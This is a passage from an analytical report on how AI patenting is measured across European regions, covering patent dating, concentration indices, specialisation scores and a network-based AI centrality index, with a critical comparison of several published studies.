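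Finally, the year assigned to a patent depends on which date is used. If the Paris company first filed on 1 December 2019 and applied to the EPO a year later, its patent is counted in 2019 by priority date, 2020 by EPO application date, 2021 by publication date and about 2025 by grant date.

The choice of date can change a ranking. When the OECD counted the EPO patents granted to its member countries for 2000, Germany ranked first and the United States second by priority date, but the order was reversed by grant date. D'Alessandro and colleagues use the priority year. Evgenidis and colleagues say in one place that their patents were published between 2003 and 2021 and in another that they were filed in those years. The gap of up to a year and a half between filing and publication hardly affects a total over 19 years, but it could shift the apparent start of a boom.

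An advantage of counting patents by publication date is that the count for a year is complete as soon as the year ends, whereas counts by priority date are always missing patents from the most recent years. The delay can be longer than the 18 months before publication, because a company that uses the PCT route can wait 31 months before taking its application to the EPO. According to the OECD, information about that step becomes available only 36 months after the priority date.

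Suppose European inventors produce the same number of EPO applications every year, spread evenly over the months, and that half of them go through the PCT. A researcher who downloads the EPO data on 1 January 2023 would see the following:

| Priority year | Share of applications visible |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 100% |
| 2020 | 50% |
| 2021 | 25% |
| 2022 | 0% |

The researcher would see a sharp drop even though nothing had changed. The missing patents can also distort comparisons between regions, because some applicants use the PCT more than others. If Stockholm's companies filed 75% of their applications through the PCT and Oberbayern's filed 25%, only 25% of Stockholm's applications from 2020 would be visible, compared with 75% of Oberbayern's. Oberbayern would then appear to have three times Stockholm's output even if both regions had filed the same number of applications.

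D'Alessandro and colleagues group their data into four-year periods to smooth out annual swings. The grouping also reduces the effect of late data but does not remove it. If half the patents from the last year of a period are missing, the total for the period is about an eighth too low.

Statisticians can also estimate the number of missing patents, a method the OECD calls "nowcasting". If 60% of last year's PCT applications went on to the EPO and there are 1,100 PCT applications this year, they would expect about 660 to go on to the EPO. The OECD warns that such estimates are unreliable for countries with few patents, and most regions have far fewer AI patents than a small country has patents of all kinds. Leaving out the last three priority years before the download is therefore safer for regional work.

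## Measuring how much the leading regions hold

After assigning every AI patent to a region, researchers usually summarise the few hundred regional counts with the share held by the top regions, a Gini coefficient or a Herfindahl index. These measures can give quite different impressions of the same counts, mainly because they treat small and empty regions differently.

### Three measures of concentration

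Suppose a country has ten regions and 100 AI patents, divided 40, 20, 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2.

The top share is the percentage of all patents that the leading regions hold. Here the top three hold 70%, and the top tenth, which is a single region, holds 40%. The measure is useful because anyone can check it from a short published list. But it doesn't show how patents are divided within the leading group or among the other regions. The top three would still hold 70% if they had 50, 10 and 10 patents.

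The Lorenz curve uses the whole list. To draw it, a researcher ranks the regions from fewest patents to most and plots the running total. In the example, the bottom half of the regions hold 16% of the patents and the bottom nine-tenths hold 60%. If all regions had the same number, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. It can also be calculated without drawing anything:

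Gini = sum of the differences between all pairs of regions / (2 × number of regions² × average count)

The Gini coefficient is based on the sum of the differences in patent counts between every pair of regions, counting each pair in both orders and ignoring minus signs. It is 0 if all regions have the same number of patents and close to 1 if one region has them all. For the ten regions it is 0.52. A country where five regions had 20 patents each and five had none would have almost the same Gini, 0.50, despite having no dominant hub.

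The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared shares:

Herfindahl = 0.40² + 0.20² + 0.10² + … + 0.02² = 0.226

Its inverse, 4.4, is easier to interpret. The patents are as concentrated as if they were split equally among 4.4 regions. Squaring the shares gives the largest regions most of the weight, and the leader alone contributes 0.16 of the 0.226. The index therefore detects dominant hubs well but barely changes when patents shift among small regions.

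Now suppose the statistician extends the map to ten more regions, none of which has any AI patents.

| Measure | Ten regions | With ten empty regions added |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top three | 70% | 70% |
| Share of the top tenth | 40% | 60% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Herfindahl index | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| Inverse of the Herfindahl index | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The hubs have not changed, but the top tenth now contains two regions instead of one, and the Gini coefficient has risen by almost half. This matters in Europe because studies cover different countries, and many regions have few AI patents or none. The share held by a fixed number of regions and the Herfindahl index are safer for comparing studies that cover different sets of regions.

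None of these measures adjusts for population, so the top shares reported in the AI studies favour populous regions such as Île-de-France. *Geographic Concentration and Spatial Inequality* (Christ, 2010), which covers all European patenting, compares each region's share of patents with its share of inhabitants. In its version of the Gini coefficient, a region with 3% of the people and 3% of the patents adds nothing to inequality.

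### What the studies found

The table lists the ten leading regions in the two studies that published regional counts. The shares are percentages of all the AI patents each team identified, 5,312 and 208,634 respectively.

| Rank | Buarque and colleagues, 1980–2013 | AI patents | Share | Evgenidis and colleagues, 2003–2021 | AI patents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Île-de-France | 293 | 5.5% | Île-de-France | 24,210 | 11.6% |
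| 2 | Oberbayern | 280 | 5.3% | Oberbayern | 24,137 | 11.6% |
| 3 | Mittelfranken | 172 | 3.2% | Stockholm | 16,371 | 7.8% |
| 4 | Noord-Brabant | 137 | 2.6% | Noord-Brabant | 15,600 | 7.5% |
| 5 | Stuttgart | 120 | 2.3% | Helsinki-Uusimaa | 8,475 | 4.1% |
| 6 | Karlsruhe | 106 | 2.0% | Stuttgart | 7,037 | 3.4% |
| 7 | Darmstadt | 77 | 1.4% | Karlsruhe | 4,180 | 2.0% |
| 8 | East Anglia | 72 | 1.4% | Inner London – West | 3,755 | 1.8% |
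| 9 | Köln | 72 | 1.4% | Zurich | 3,207 | 1.5% |
| 10 | Lombardia | 70 | 1.3% | Darmstadt | 3,068 | 1.5% |
| | Top ten | 1,399 | 26% | Top ten | 110,040 | 53% |

Six regions appear on both lists, and Île-de-France and Oberbayern lead both, almost level. Mittelfranken, the region around Nuremberg, is third in the earlier study but is not in the top twenty in the later one.

Buarque and colleagues divided Europe into 230 regions, so the top tenth consists of 23. They give its share of AI patents as 39.3% in one part of the paper and 39.9% in another. The discrepancy is probably harmless, because their full table lists only 22 regions, which together hold 2,092 patents, or 39.4%. Adding a 23rd region with a little under 30 patents would bring the share to 39.9%.

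The 75% share that Evgenidis and colleagues report for the top tenth of regions is harder to reproduce. Their table lists the top 20 regions, which hold 133,875 AI patents, or 64%. The twentieth has 2,119. Even if each of the next ten had as many, the top 30 would hold only 74%. Reaching 75% would take at least 31 regions, which is a tenth of roughly 310. The team does not state how many regions it used, but D'Alessandro and colleagues used 302 for 34 countries, so a study of only the EU, the UK and Switzerland probably used fewer. The top tenth's share is probably in the low seventies.

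*The geography of artificial intelligence in European regions* (Buarque, Casas and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent regional count. The team, which includes several members of the 2019 team, again used EPO data, this time for 1980 to 2019 and for the EU only. They found more than 27,000 AI patent families, about five times as many as in the 2019 study. In a summary, they describe the distribution as "highly skewed" and attribute "the bulk" of applications to a very small group of regions, mostly in Germany, France, Sweden, the Netherlands and northern Italy. "The bulk" suggests more than half, but the summary does not give a top share or the number of regions in the group, so it supports the general finding but does not help to choose between 39% and 75%.

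### A Herfindahl index from the published tables

A reader can estimate a Herfindahl index for both studies, even though neither table lists every region. In the data of Evgenidis and colleagues, Île-de-France has a share of 0.116, which squares to 0.0135. Oberbayern adds 0.0134, Stockholm 0.0062 and Noord-Brabant 0.0056. The other 16 regions together add only 0.0053, for a total of 0.0439.

The unlisted regions hold the remaining 74,759 patents. If these were spread very thinly, their squared shares would add almost nothing to the index, which would stay at about 0.044. The index would be highest if they were packed into as few regions as possible. None of these regions can have more than 2,119 patents, so this would take 36 regions, which would add 0.0036. The index therefore lies between 0.044 and 0.048, and its inverse between 21 and 23. The range is narrow, even though the regional split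 is missing for more than a third of the patents, because the index depends so heavily on the leading regions.

The same method gives a wider range for the 2019 table, where the unlisted regions hold 61% of the patents.

| Measure | Buarque and colleagues | Evgenidis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top three | 14% | 31% |
| Share of the top tenth, as published | 39% | 75% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.012–0.016 | 0.044–0.048 |
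| Equal-sized regions with the same index | 64–81 | 21–23 |

The studies differ even more by this measure than by their headline figures. In the first, European AI patenting is about as spread out as it would be if 64 to 81 regions held equal shares. In the second, it is about as spread out as it would be among 22 equal regions. Four regions hold 38% of the patents in the second study, nearly the same share as 22 regions hold in the first.

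### Why 39% and 75% differ

Some of the gap arises because the studies count different numbers of regions in the top tenth. If Evgenidis and colleagues had also counted only 23 regions, the share would have been between 64% and 67%, which would narrow the 36-point gap by at least eight points. This doesn't explain why the top three's share more than doubles between the studies, because that share doesn't depend on how many regions each study includes.

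Coverage makes little difference to the listed regions' share. Three Swiss regions appear only in the later table, and removing them entirely from the later data lowers the share from 64% to 63%.

What remains comes from five regions:

| Region | Share, 1980–2013 | Share, 2003–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Île-de-France | 5.5% | 11.6% |
| Oberbayern | 5.3% | 11.6% |
| Stockholm | 1.2% | 7.8% |
| Noord-Brabant | 2.6% | 7.5% |
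| Helsinki-Uusimaa | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| These five together | 15% | 43% |
| The next 17 regions in each study | 24% | 22–24% |

Outside these five, the leading regions hold practically the same share in both studies. The studies therefore differ mainly on how far a few regions lead the rest of Europe's upper tier, not on whether that tier dominates AI patenting. Any good explanation of the difference has to account for Stockholm's share rising more than sixfold and Helsinki's fivefold.

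The most obvious possible explanation is that the two studies define AI patents differently. The broad filter that Evgenidis and colleagues used may count some ordinary telecoms, audio and imaging patents as AI. Such patents would be most common in telecoms and electronics centres like Stockholm, which has Ericsson, Helsinki, which has Nokia, and Noord-Brabant, which developed around the electronics company Philips. Even if all the additional patents do concern AI, the two studies measured the concentration of different sets of patents.

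The earlier study also stops in 2013, before most of the growth in deep learning, and the hubs may have pulled ahead since. The published figures allow a rough test of this for Stockholm. Evgenidis and colleagues' annual count starts at 8,154 in 2003 and trends upwards, so the years up to 2013 should make up at least 43% of their total. If Stockholm's share in those years had been 1.2%, as in the earlier study, it would have needed to average about 13% afterwards to reach 7.8% overall, but its share in 2021 was about 10%. Change over time is therefore unlikely to explain Stockholm's higher share in the later study on its own, unless the region was already growing fast before 2013 and that growth is averaged out over the earlier study's long period.

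The counting rule probably matters less, because the later study's majority rule can explain only a small part of the concentration. Buarque and colleagues do not say how they counted patents whose inventors lived in different regions. If they counted each of these patents once in every region where an inventor lived, the regional counts would add up to more than 5,312, and dividing by 5,312 would overstate the hubs' share.

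That denominator may also include patents that were never assigned to a region, which would make the calculated share too low. Buarque and colleagues report that most regions have no AI patents and most of the others have very few. But 3,220 of the 5,312 patents lie outside their table, where no region can have more than 43. Those patents would be spread across at least 75 regions, even if each had 43. At a more realistic average of 20, they would be spread across 161, and only about 50 of the 230 regions could have none. The statement about empty regions may refer to single five-year periods, or some of the 5,312 patents may never have been assigned to a region. If 1,000 were unassigned, the share of the 22 listed regions would be 49% instead of 39%. This is less of a problem in the later study, because its team assigned about 98% of its AI patents to regions.

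The number of regions and the countries covered together explain perhaps a quarter of the gap. The papers don't provide enough data to reliably separate the effect of how they define AI patents from the effect of the years they cover. That would require regional counts from both filters for the overlapping years, 2003 to 2013. The definition looks like the larger influence, since the extra concentration appears so strongly in the telecoms regions.

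### Is AI more concentrated than patenting in general?

Paris and Munich would be near the top of almost any list of European patents, so a high share of AI patents in the leading regions means little unless it is compared with their share of other patents. Both tables list non-AI patents beside AI patents, but adding up the non-AI column and dividing by the total in the text gives results that make no sense.

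The non-AI patent column in the 2019 table probably uses a different unit from the study's total of "over 1.4 million" applications. The column lists 1,386,874 non-AI patents for the 22 regions. If the units were the same, those regions would hold about 99% of Europe's non-AI patents and the other 208 almost none, which is plainly false. The total looks right. Christ counted about 905,000 European applications to the EPO from 1977 to 2004, with some 55,000 a year by the end, and nine more years at that rate would bring the figure to 1.4 million. The column may, for example, count every inventor separately. Christ's data had 1.6 million inventor records for those 905,000 patents.

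The 2025 table has a milder version of the same problem. Its 20 regions have 64% of the AI patents in the study, but their 881,054 non-AI patents would be 76% of the non-AI total. AI would then make up 13% of patents in the leading AI regions and 21% everywhere else, which is very hard to believe. One possible cause is that the non-AI column covers the team's full dataset, which starts in 1980 and contains about two million patents, while the AI column covers only 2003 to 2021. Figures for single regions, such as the 35% of Stockholm's patents that count as AI, are doubtful for the same reason. Comparisons between regions in the table are safer if the mismatch affects all of them about equally.

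On that assumption, a reader can compare the columns without the totals by measuring how unevenly each column is divided among the listed regions. The Herfindahl index among the 20 regions in the 2025 table is 0.107 for AI patents and 0.098 for other patents. Among the 22 regions in the 2019 table, it is 0.069 for AI patents and 0.065 for other patents. AI patents are only slightly more concentrated in both cases. This comparison is limited because it leaves out all the regions below the hubs, which are the most likely to have ordinary patents but no AI patents.

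A better comparison applies one procedure to several technologies. Lotti and Nobile (2025) did this in *Reviving Europe's Innovation Edge*, using EPO and international applications for AI and green technologies. They conclude that AI patenting is more concentrated across Europe and more dominated by firms than green patenting. In *The geography of innovation*, Lotti and Nobile (2025) describe a similar pattern in Italy, with AI patenting concentrated in the industrial North and green patenting spread more broadly. They give no index, so the size of the contrast is unknown. Green technology is also a very broad category, which includes wind turbines, insulation and cleaner engines, so one would expect it to be spread over more places.

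Christ gives figures, though not for AI specifically. He divided EPO applications into 43 technology fields, counting each application in full in every field it covered. He then used fractional counting to assign them to 819 small regions, most the size of a county or district. The table gives annual averages for 2002 to 2004.

| Technology | Patents a year | Share of the largest region | Herfindahl index | Equal-sized regions |
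|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 54,978 | 3.6% | 0.008 | 125 |
| Six high-tech fields combined | 10,672 | 6.1% | 0.015 | 67 |
| Office machinery and computers | 4,685 | 11.9% | 0.024 | 42 |
| Motor vehicles | 5,572 | 13.2% | 0.025 | 40 |
| Telecommunications | 5,223 | 6.5% | 0.017 | 59 |
| Pharmaceuticals | 5,962 | 2.8% | 0.010 | 100 |
| Medical equipment | 3,612 | 3.2% | 0.007 | 143 |
| Tobacco products | 58 | 20.1% | 0.088 | 11 |
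| Paints and varnishes | 22 | 6.1% | 0.026 | 38 |

The field closest to AI is office machinery and computers, which includes the codes for machine learning, image processing and speech recognition. Its index is three times that of all patents together. This comparison overstates how unusual computing is, because cars cluster in one set of regions and drugs in another, and adding them up evens out the total. Computing was about twice as concentrated as the middle-ranking field, which has an index of 0.012. Eight of the 43 fields, including motor vehicles, were more concentrated than computing.

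These values cannot be compared directly with the AI indices calculated earlier, because they are based on smaller regions. Merging two regions always raises the Herfindahl index if both have patents, since the square of a sum is larger than the sum of the squares. The index for computing would therefore be well above 0.024 on the larger NUTS-2 regions, and Evgenidis and colleagues' range of 0.044 to 0.048 for AI may be no higher than that. The range for the 2019 study, 0.012 to 0.016, is below even the small-region figure for computing. This is surprising because most of the AI patents in that study have computing codes. AI may have been more dispersed than computing as a whole in those years, or the total of 5,312 may include many patents that the team could not assign to a region.

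AI patenting is probably more concentrated than European patenting as a whole, largely because patenting in computing and electronics is. There is no good evidence yet that AI patenting is more concentrated than patenting in those parent technologies. For the United States and China, Fang and colleagues calculate the share of new AI patents granted outside the early hubs each year, and the same share for non-AI patents. European researchers could repeat this with the data they already have, which could settle the question.

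### How chance makes small counts look concentrated

Concentration measures may also be misleading for small fields. Tobacco and paints, in the last two rows of Christ's table, are among the most concentrated fields and also among the smallest. Christ suspects that the small number of patents affects the measures.

A region cannot have half a patent under whole counting, so when there are fewer patents than regions, some regions must have none, however similar they are. Suppose 230 regions are identical and each new patent is equally likely to come from any of them. The table shows the result expected on average.

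| Number of patents | Regions with none | Share of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 149 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 19% |
| 5,312 | 0 | 14% |

If only 100 patents were distributed among regions at random, the top tenth of regions would hold a larger share than Buarque and colleagues found for AI. Those regions would lead only by chance, and a different set would probably lead the next year.

Chance affects the Herfindahl index in a similar way. With N patents, the expected value is approximately:

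expected index = true index + (1 − true index) / N

There were about 66 paint patents over the three years, so chance contributes roughly 0.015 of the 0.026. The remaining 0.011 is close to the value for a typical field. For tobacco, which had 175 patents, chance contributes only about 0.006, leaving more than 0.08. Tobacco patenting really was concentrated, presumably because so few companies do it.

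The formula treats every patent as a separate draw, but patents can come in related groups. If one laboratory files 20 applications on variations of a single invention, they all land in the same region and behave more like one draw than 20. The formula therefore underestimates the contribution of chance, especially for a technology in which a few companies file many patents.

Chance has little effect on the published totals for AI in Europe as a whole. In the smaller study, chance alone would give the top tenth of regions about 14% of the 5,312 patents, or somewhat more if filings came in clusters, but they actually hold 39%. In the larger study, the effect of chance is negligible. It becomes serious when researchers divide the data further. For example, Buarque and colleagues found only seven AI applications published in 1987. If each belongs to one region, the top 23 regions necessarily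 hold 100% of them.

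## Measuring which regions specialise in AI and how well it connects to their other technologies

Île-de-France and Oberbayern have the most AI patents in both published tables, but they also have the most patents of other kinds, so a large count may show only that a region patents a lot. Economists compare AI's share of a region's patents with AI's share of all European patents to see whether the region specialises in AI. They also look at which technology codes appear together on the region's patents to see how AI connects to its other work.

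### Revealed technological advantage

The usual measure of specialisation is revealed technological advantage (RTA):

RTA = (region's AI patents / all the region's patents) / (Europe's AI patents / all Europe's patents)

An RTA of 2 means that AI's share of the region's patents is twice the European share. Most studies call a region specialised if its RTA is 1 or more. The economist Béla Balassa devised the index for exports, and researchers later applied it to patents, jobs and scientific papers. *Inferring comparative advantage via entropy maximization* (Bruno, Mazzilli and colleagues, 2023) describes the index as comparing an actual number with an expected one. If 15% of European patents concern AI, a region with 1,000 patents would be expected to have 150 AI patents. If it has 300, its RTA is 2.

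The table applies the formula to five hubs, using counts from Evgenidis and colleagues. It gives two RTA values for each hub because the European share is uncertain.

| Region | AI patents | Other patents | AI share | RTA if Europe's share is 15% | RTA if Europe's share is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 16,371 | 30,042 | 35% | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Helsinki-Uusimaa | 8,475 | 20,899 | 29% | 1.9 | 2.8 |
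| Noord-Brabant | 15,600 | 46,055 | 25% | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Île-de-France | 24,210 | 147,615 | 14% | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Oberbayern | 24,137 | 175,527 | 12% | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The European share is 15% if both columns cover 2003 to 2021, and about 10% if the column of other patents starts in 1980. The two largest hubs have specialisation scores below 1 in the first case and above 1 in the second, so these figures don't show whether they specialise in AI.

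The order of the regions does not depend on the European share, because every region's share is divided by it. The order could still be wrong if the older patents inflate some regions' totals more than others, but to put Oberbayern level with Stockholm, they would have to inflate Oberbayern's count of other patents about four times as much as Stockholm's. On these counts, the two largest hubs are the least specialised of the five. Among all 20 regions in the study's table, Île-de-France ranks seventh by AI share and Oberbayern tenth. West Finland, which is last by count, ranks third with 28%.

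The earlier count by Buarque and colleagues almost reverses this order. For every 10,000 other patents in their table, Oberbayern has 21 AI patents, Île-de-France 17, Noord-Brabant and Stockholm 16 each, and Helsinki 13. Mittelfranken ranks first among their leading regions, with 37. The table's two columns probably use different units, so the levels mean little, but the comparison between regions should roughly hold.

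The Nordic regions may have turned towards AI after 2013, when the earlier data end. But another column in the same table points to the filter. This column gives each region's share of Europe's patents in the twelve technology codes where AI patents are most common, mainly computing and communications codes. Buarque and colleagues present these shares as a difference between the leaders and other regions that goes beyond size. The shares still reflect size, though, since their average of 0.43% is one divided by the 230 regions. When each share is divided by the region's other patents, Helsinki and Stockholm rank first and second of the 22 regions and Île-de-France eleventh.

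Helsinki and Stockholm specialised in computing and communications even in the earlier data, but not in AI as the narrow filter defines it. The broad filter's ranking looks more like the ranking for computing and communications as a whole, which is further evidence that the filter labels some ordinary patents in those fields as AI.

### Where the index misleads

RTA is least reliable for regions with few patents. If two of a region's ten patents concern AI, its AI share is 20%. AI makes up about 0.4% of European patents in the data of Buarque and colleagues, so this region would have an RTA of about 50 and outrank every hub, even though both patents could come from the same laboratory. With the broad filter, two AI patents out of ten would put the region ahead of Île-de-France and Oberbayern, and four would put it ahead of Stockholm.

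The cut-off at 1 can also make a small change in patent counts look like a new specialisation. Suppose AI makes up 15% of European patents and a region has 100 patents a year. With 14 AI patents its RTA is 0.93, and with 16 it is 1.07, so a study of which regions "enter" AI would count those two extra patents as a new specialisation. The region could even enter without an increase in AI patents. If its other patents fell from 86 to 76, the same 14 AI patents would give it an RTA of 1.04.

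How much the choice of cut-off matters depends on how researchers use the result. *The Software Complexity of Nations* (2024) tried cut-offs of 0.75, 1 and 1.25 for countries' specialisation in programming languages. Countries' complexity scores barely changed, and the scores at 0.75 and 1.25 had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with those at the standard cut-off of 1. However, one regression result was statistically significant at 0.75 and 1, but not at 1.25.

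Large, varied economies also tend to score low. *The Economic Complexity of US Metropolitan Areas* (2019) uses the same index for jobs, and New York scores only 0.27 for petrol stations. Cities with many unusual industries often score below 1 for common ones, because the unusual industries make up part of total employment. Oberbayern's patents on cars and medical devices similarly lower its RTA in AI, although they do not reduce the size of its AI laboratories.

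### Remedies

The simplest remedy is a minimum count. A study might ignore regions with fewer than 100 patents, or call a region specialised only if it also has at least 20 AI patents. *The Economic Complexity of US Metropolitan Areas* addresses the opposite problem, that the index can overlook industries in large cities. It tests a rule that counts an industry as present wherever it employs more than 50 people, whatever the index. Under this rule, a small city with only a handful of jobs in an industry still counts if its index is high.

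Pooling several years also helps. *Urban Economic Fitness and Complexity from Patent Data* (2022) calculates the index for cities over five-year windows. A region with ten patents a year would have 50 in each window. However, pooling makes it harder to tell when a region became specialised.

A statistical test also accounts for how many patents a region has. If 15% of European patents concern AI, a region with ten patents has a 5% chance of getting four or more AI patents by luck. Among 60 such regions, about three would look more specialised than Stockholm. *Comparative Analysis of Technological Fitness and Coherence at different geographical scales* (Straccamore, Bruno and Tacchella, 2025) compares each region's patent count in a technology with 1,000 randomised versions of the data. It treats the region as active in that technology only if chance would produce a count that high at most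 5% of the time.

Bruno and colleagues rightly object that Balassa's cut-off involves no statistical test, but the version of their own test for continuous quantities, such as export values, does not solve the problem of small counts either. In that version, the probability of a result arising by chance is e^(−RTA), so a 5% threshold amounts to an RTA of about 3, whether the region has ten patents or 10,000.

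van Dam, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2020), in *An information-theoretic approach to the analysis of location and co-location patterns*, suggest starting from an assumption about each region and letting the data correct it. In practice, this means adding imaginary observations, called pseudocounts. For example, a researcher could add 100 imaginary patents to every region, 15 of them AI patents. The region with four AI patents out of ten would then have 19 out of 110, and its RTA would fall from 2.7 to about 1.2. Stockholm's would hardly change. The method also gives a margin of error for each region, which would be useful in any published ranking.

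Other remedies rescale the index. An RTA of 2 is double the average of 1 and an RTA of 0.5 is half of it, but the first is 1 above the average and the second is only 0.5 below. Taking the logarithm of the RTA removes this imbalance, as does using the symmetric version, (RTA − 1) / (RTA + 1).

| RTA | Logarithm (base 2) | Symmetric version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | undefined | −1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.33 |
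| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 5.6 | 0.96 |

Many regions have no AI patents, so their RTA is 0 and its logarithm is undefined. *Bridging the short-term and long-term dynamics of economic structural change* (2021) instead uses log(1 + RTA/c) / log(1 + 1/c), where the researcher chooses the constant c. This equals 0 when RTA is 0 and 1 when RTA is 1, and it still shrinks extreme values.

Rescaling makes averages and regressions more reliable but does not change the ranking, so the region with two AI patents out of ten would still come first in the narrow data.

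*Evaluating the principle of relatedness* (Li and Neffke, 2022) provides the best evidence on which version to use. Li and Neffke tested 32,480 ways of predicting the size and growth of industries in American cities, and looked for those in the top 10% at both tasks. Those using the raw index almost never qualified. Those using a rescaled index or the simple split at 1 did better, despite the split's faults. The data cover employment, so the result may not carry over to patents.

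### The AI Centrality Index

A region can have many AI patents that have little to do with its other inventions. Buarque and colleagues devised the AI Centrality Index (AICI) to measure how far AI connects to the rest of a region's technology. They calculate it for each region and five-year period in four steps:

1. **Build the network.** Each four-character CPC code on the region's patents becomes a point. Whenever two codes appear on the same patent, a link joins them. Links count again each time they recur.
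2. **Measure it.** Eight figures describe the network. They are the number of links, the density (the share of possible links that exist), the diameter, the average distance between points, the degree of clustering, and three measures of how far the network depends on a few central points.
3. **Remove the AI patents and measure again.** The codes stay if other patents use them.
4. **Combine the changes.** Principal components analysis, a standard technique for condensing several related variables into one, turns the eight changes into a single number.

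Suppose a region has three patents. An AI tumour detector links image processing (G06T) to medical diagnosis (A61B). An ordinary patent links medical diagnosis to materials testing (G01N), and another links image processing to television (H04N). Together they form a chain of four codes:

`G01N – A61B – G06T – H04N`

Removing the tumour detector disconnects the medical codes from the imaging codes, so AI is central to this small network. If an ordinary patent also linked G06T to A61B, removing the detector would still take away one link, but the two groups of codes would stay connected.

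The table shows selected results from the 2019 study, which covers 1980 to 2013. The average for all regions and periods is 0.56.

| Region | AI patents | AICI |
|---|---|---|
| Oberbayern | 280 | 4.85 |
| Darmstadt | 77 | 2.42 |
| East Anglia | 72 | 2.41 |
| Île-de-France | 293 | 2.36 |
| Schwaben | 43 | 1.79 |
| Noord-Brabant | 137 | 1.48 |
| Stockholm | 64 | 0.91 |
| Mittelfranken | 172 | 0.91 |
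| Helsinki-Uusimaa | 44 | 0.41 |

Mittelfranken has four times as many AI patents as Schwaben but only half its score. The number of codes per patent may explain this. A patent with two codes creates one link, while a patent with five creates ten, so a few patents with many codes can raise a region's score considerably.

Helsinki's score was below average in this study. But in *Mind the Gap*, a summary of their 2026 study, Buarque, Casas and colleagues describe its score for 2015 to 2019 as exceptionally high. They take this to mean that AI in Helsinki is branching into logistics, robotics and medical diagnostics.

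That may be right, but several things changed between the two studies. The later one covers a different period and has about five times as many AI patents. It also leaves out the United Kingdom, and the index is scaled relative to the regions in the sample. Helsinki changed too, since Nokia sold its phone business in 2014. If the region's other patents declined afterwards, its AI patents would make up a larger part of a smaller network, and its score could rise even if they were no better connected. Applying the 2019 filter to the 2015–2019 patents would show how much of the rise comes from the choice of AI patents.

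### Does integration go with volume?

Buarque and colleagues conclude in the 2019 paper that AI is most central in the regions with the most AI patents. They suggest that regions hoping to lead in AI may need to develop it together with its applications. However, removing 280 patents from a network will usually change it more than removing 40, whatever the patents are about.

Their own results suggest this is a large part of the explanation. The table shows the average change in the number of links and the average AICI for all regions and for those with the most AI patents.

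| Regions | Change in links | AICI | AICI divided by change in links |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.49 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Top quarter | 4.54 | 1.01 | 0.22 |
| Top tenth | 6.07 | 1.34 | 0.22 |
| Top twentieth | 7.91 | 1.72 | 0.22 |

The AICI rises almost exactly in step with the change in links. The changes in density, clustering and the three centrality measures would show whether AI holds a network together, as the tumour detector does in the example, but on average they are all close to zero. The index therefore seems to measure mainly how many links the AI patents add, and only slightly where those links are in the network.

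The relationship with volume is also weak among the leading regions. Across the 22 regions in the 2019 table, the correlation between AI patents and the AICI is 0.68, but it drops to 0.13 without Oberbayern and Île-de-France. Buarque and colleagues looked at a wider group, the top quarter of regions, and still found a clearly positive relationship after leaving out Paris, Munich and Turin. Both results can be true because the wider group includes many regions with few AI patents and low scores.

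A fairer test, which needs no new data, would compare AI patents with other patents from the same region. If a region has 50 AI patents, a researcher could remove 50 randomly chosen non-AI patents, recalculate the index, and repeat this 1,000 times. AI would be unusually central only if removing the AI patents changed the network more than nearly all of the random removals did. Until someone runs this test, the AICI is weak evidence that integration helps a region produce more AI patents. Even a convincing correlation would not show which causes the other, because a region with many AI patents has more chances to combine AI with other technologies.

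D'Alessandro and colleagues ask the reverse question, whether regions with more AI patents also patent more in other fields. They find that these regions do, across 670 technology classes, even after allowing for how close each class is to the region's existing strengths. This fits the idea that AI supports other technologies. But it is also a correlation, and regions with good engineers and rich companies may patent more in every field.

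### Publications point to different places

Regional specialisation in AI looks very different when measured by publications instead of patents. A February 2026 analysis of papers from 2015 to 2024 in 781 NUTS-3 regions used the symmetric version of the specialisation index. Its ranking left out regions with fewer than 200 papers in computing and electrical engineering, to limit the problem of small counts.

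Burgas in Bulgaria came first, with a score of 0.82, meaning AI's share of its papers was about ten times the European share. The Olomouc region in the Czech Republic was second, Giessen in Germany third and Granada in Spain fourth. Of the top 20, only Giessen was in Europe's traditional scientific core, and the others were in Spain or in central and eastern Europe. Even by number of papers, Warsaw came first, ahead of Paris and Madrid. The regional boundaries probably contributed, because NUTS-3 separates the city of Paris from Essonne, where much of the University of Paris-Saclay is.

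Specialisation in AI had almost no correlation with citations. AI papers from Granada received about two and a half times the European average number of citations, while those from Burgas received fewer than average. Papers from Fyn in Denmark, which does not specialise in AI, received more than four times the average.

The analysis is unclear about what it compares AI with. Its formula divides AI papers by all of a region's papers, but its discussion describes the result as AI's share of computing research. If the discussion is right, a region with little computing research could score highly because of one active AI group.

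Publications and patents differ partly because universities write most of the papers but own few of the patents. Spain as a whole does very well in AI papers but only modestly in AI patents. The definitions of AI also differ. The analysis counted papers on a single research topic, AI and machine learning, whereas the broad patent filter was trained mostly on examples of computer vision and speech recognition.

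But some of the contrast comes from comparing specialisation in papers with volume in patents. The published patent tables list only the regions with the most AI patents, so they would leave out a small region with a high RTA. *The urban geography of artificial intelligence in Europe* (Lenzi, 2025) covers AI patents in all European cities from 2000 to 2015. It finds that AI also develops in intermediate and less technologically advanced cities, although technology in general tends to favour the major centres. A ranking of all regions by RTA, with a minimum count and margins of error, would show whether the periphery specialises in AI patents as well as papers.

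## Checking whether concentration is rising or falling

People who say that AI patenting in Europe is becoming more concentrated may mean that the leading regions' share is growing, that the same regions keep leading, or that fewer regions patent at all. Each can be true without the others. The table shows a hypothetical country with five regions and 100 AI patents, and three ways the next 100 patents could be distributed.

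| Region | Earlier | Leader loses share | Leader changes | More regions patent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Leading region's share | 50% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Leading region | A | A | B | A |
| Regions with patents | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

A study that reports only the leader's share would detect the change in just one of the three cases.

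### Why cumulative counts hide recent change

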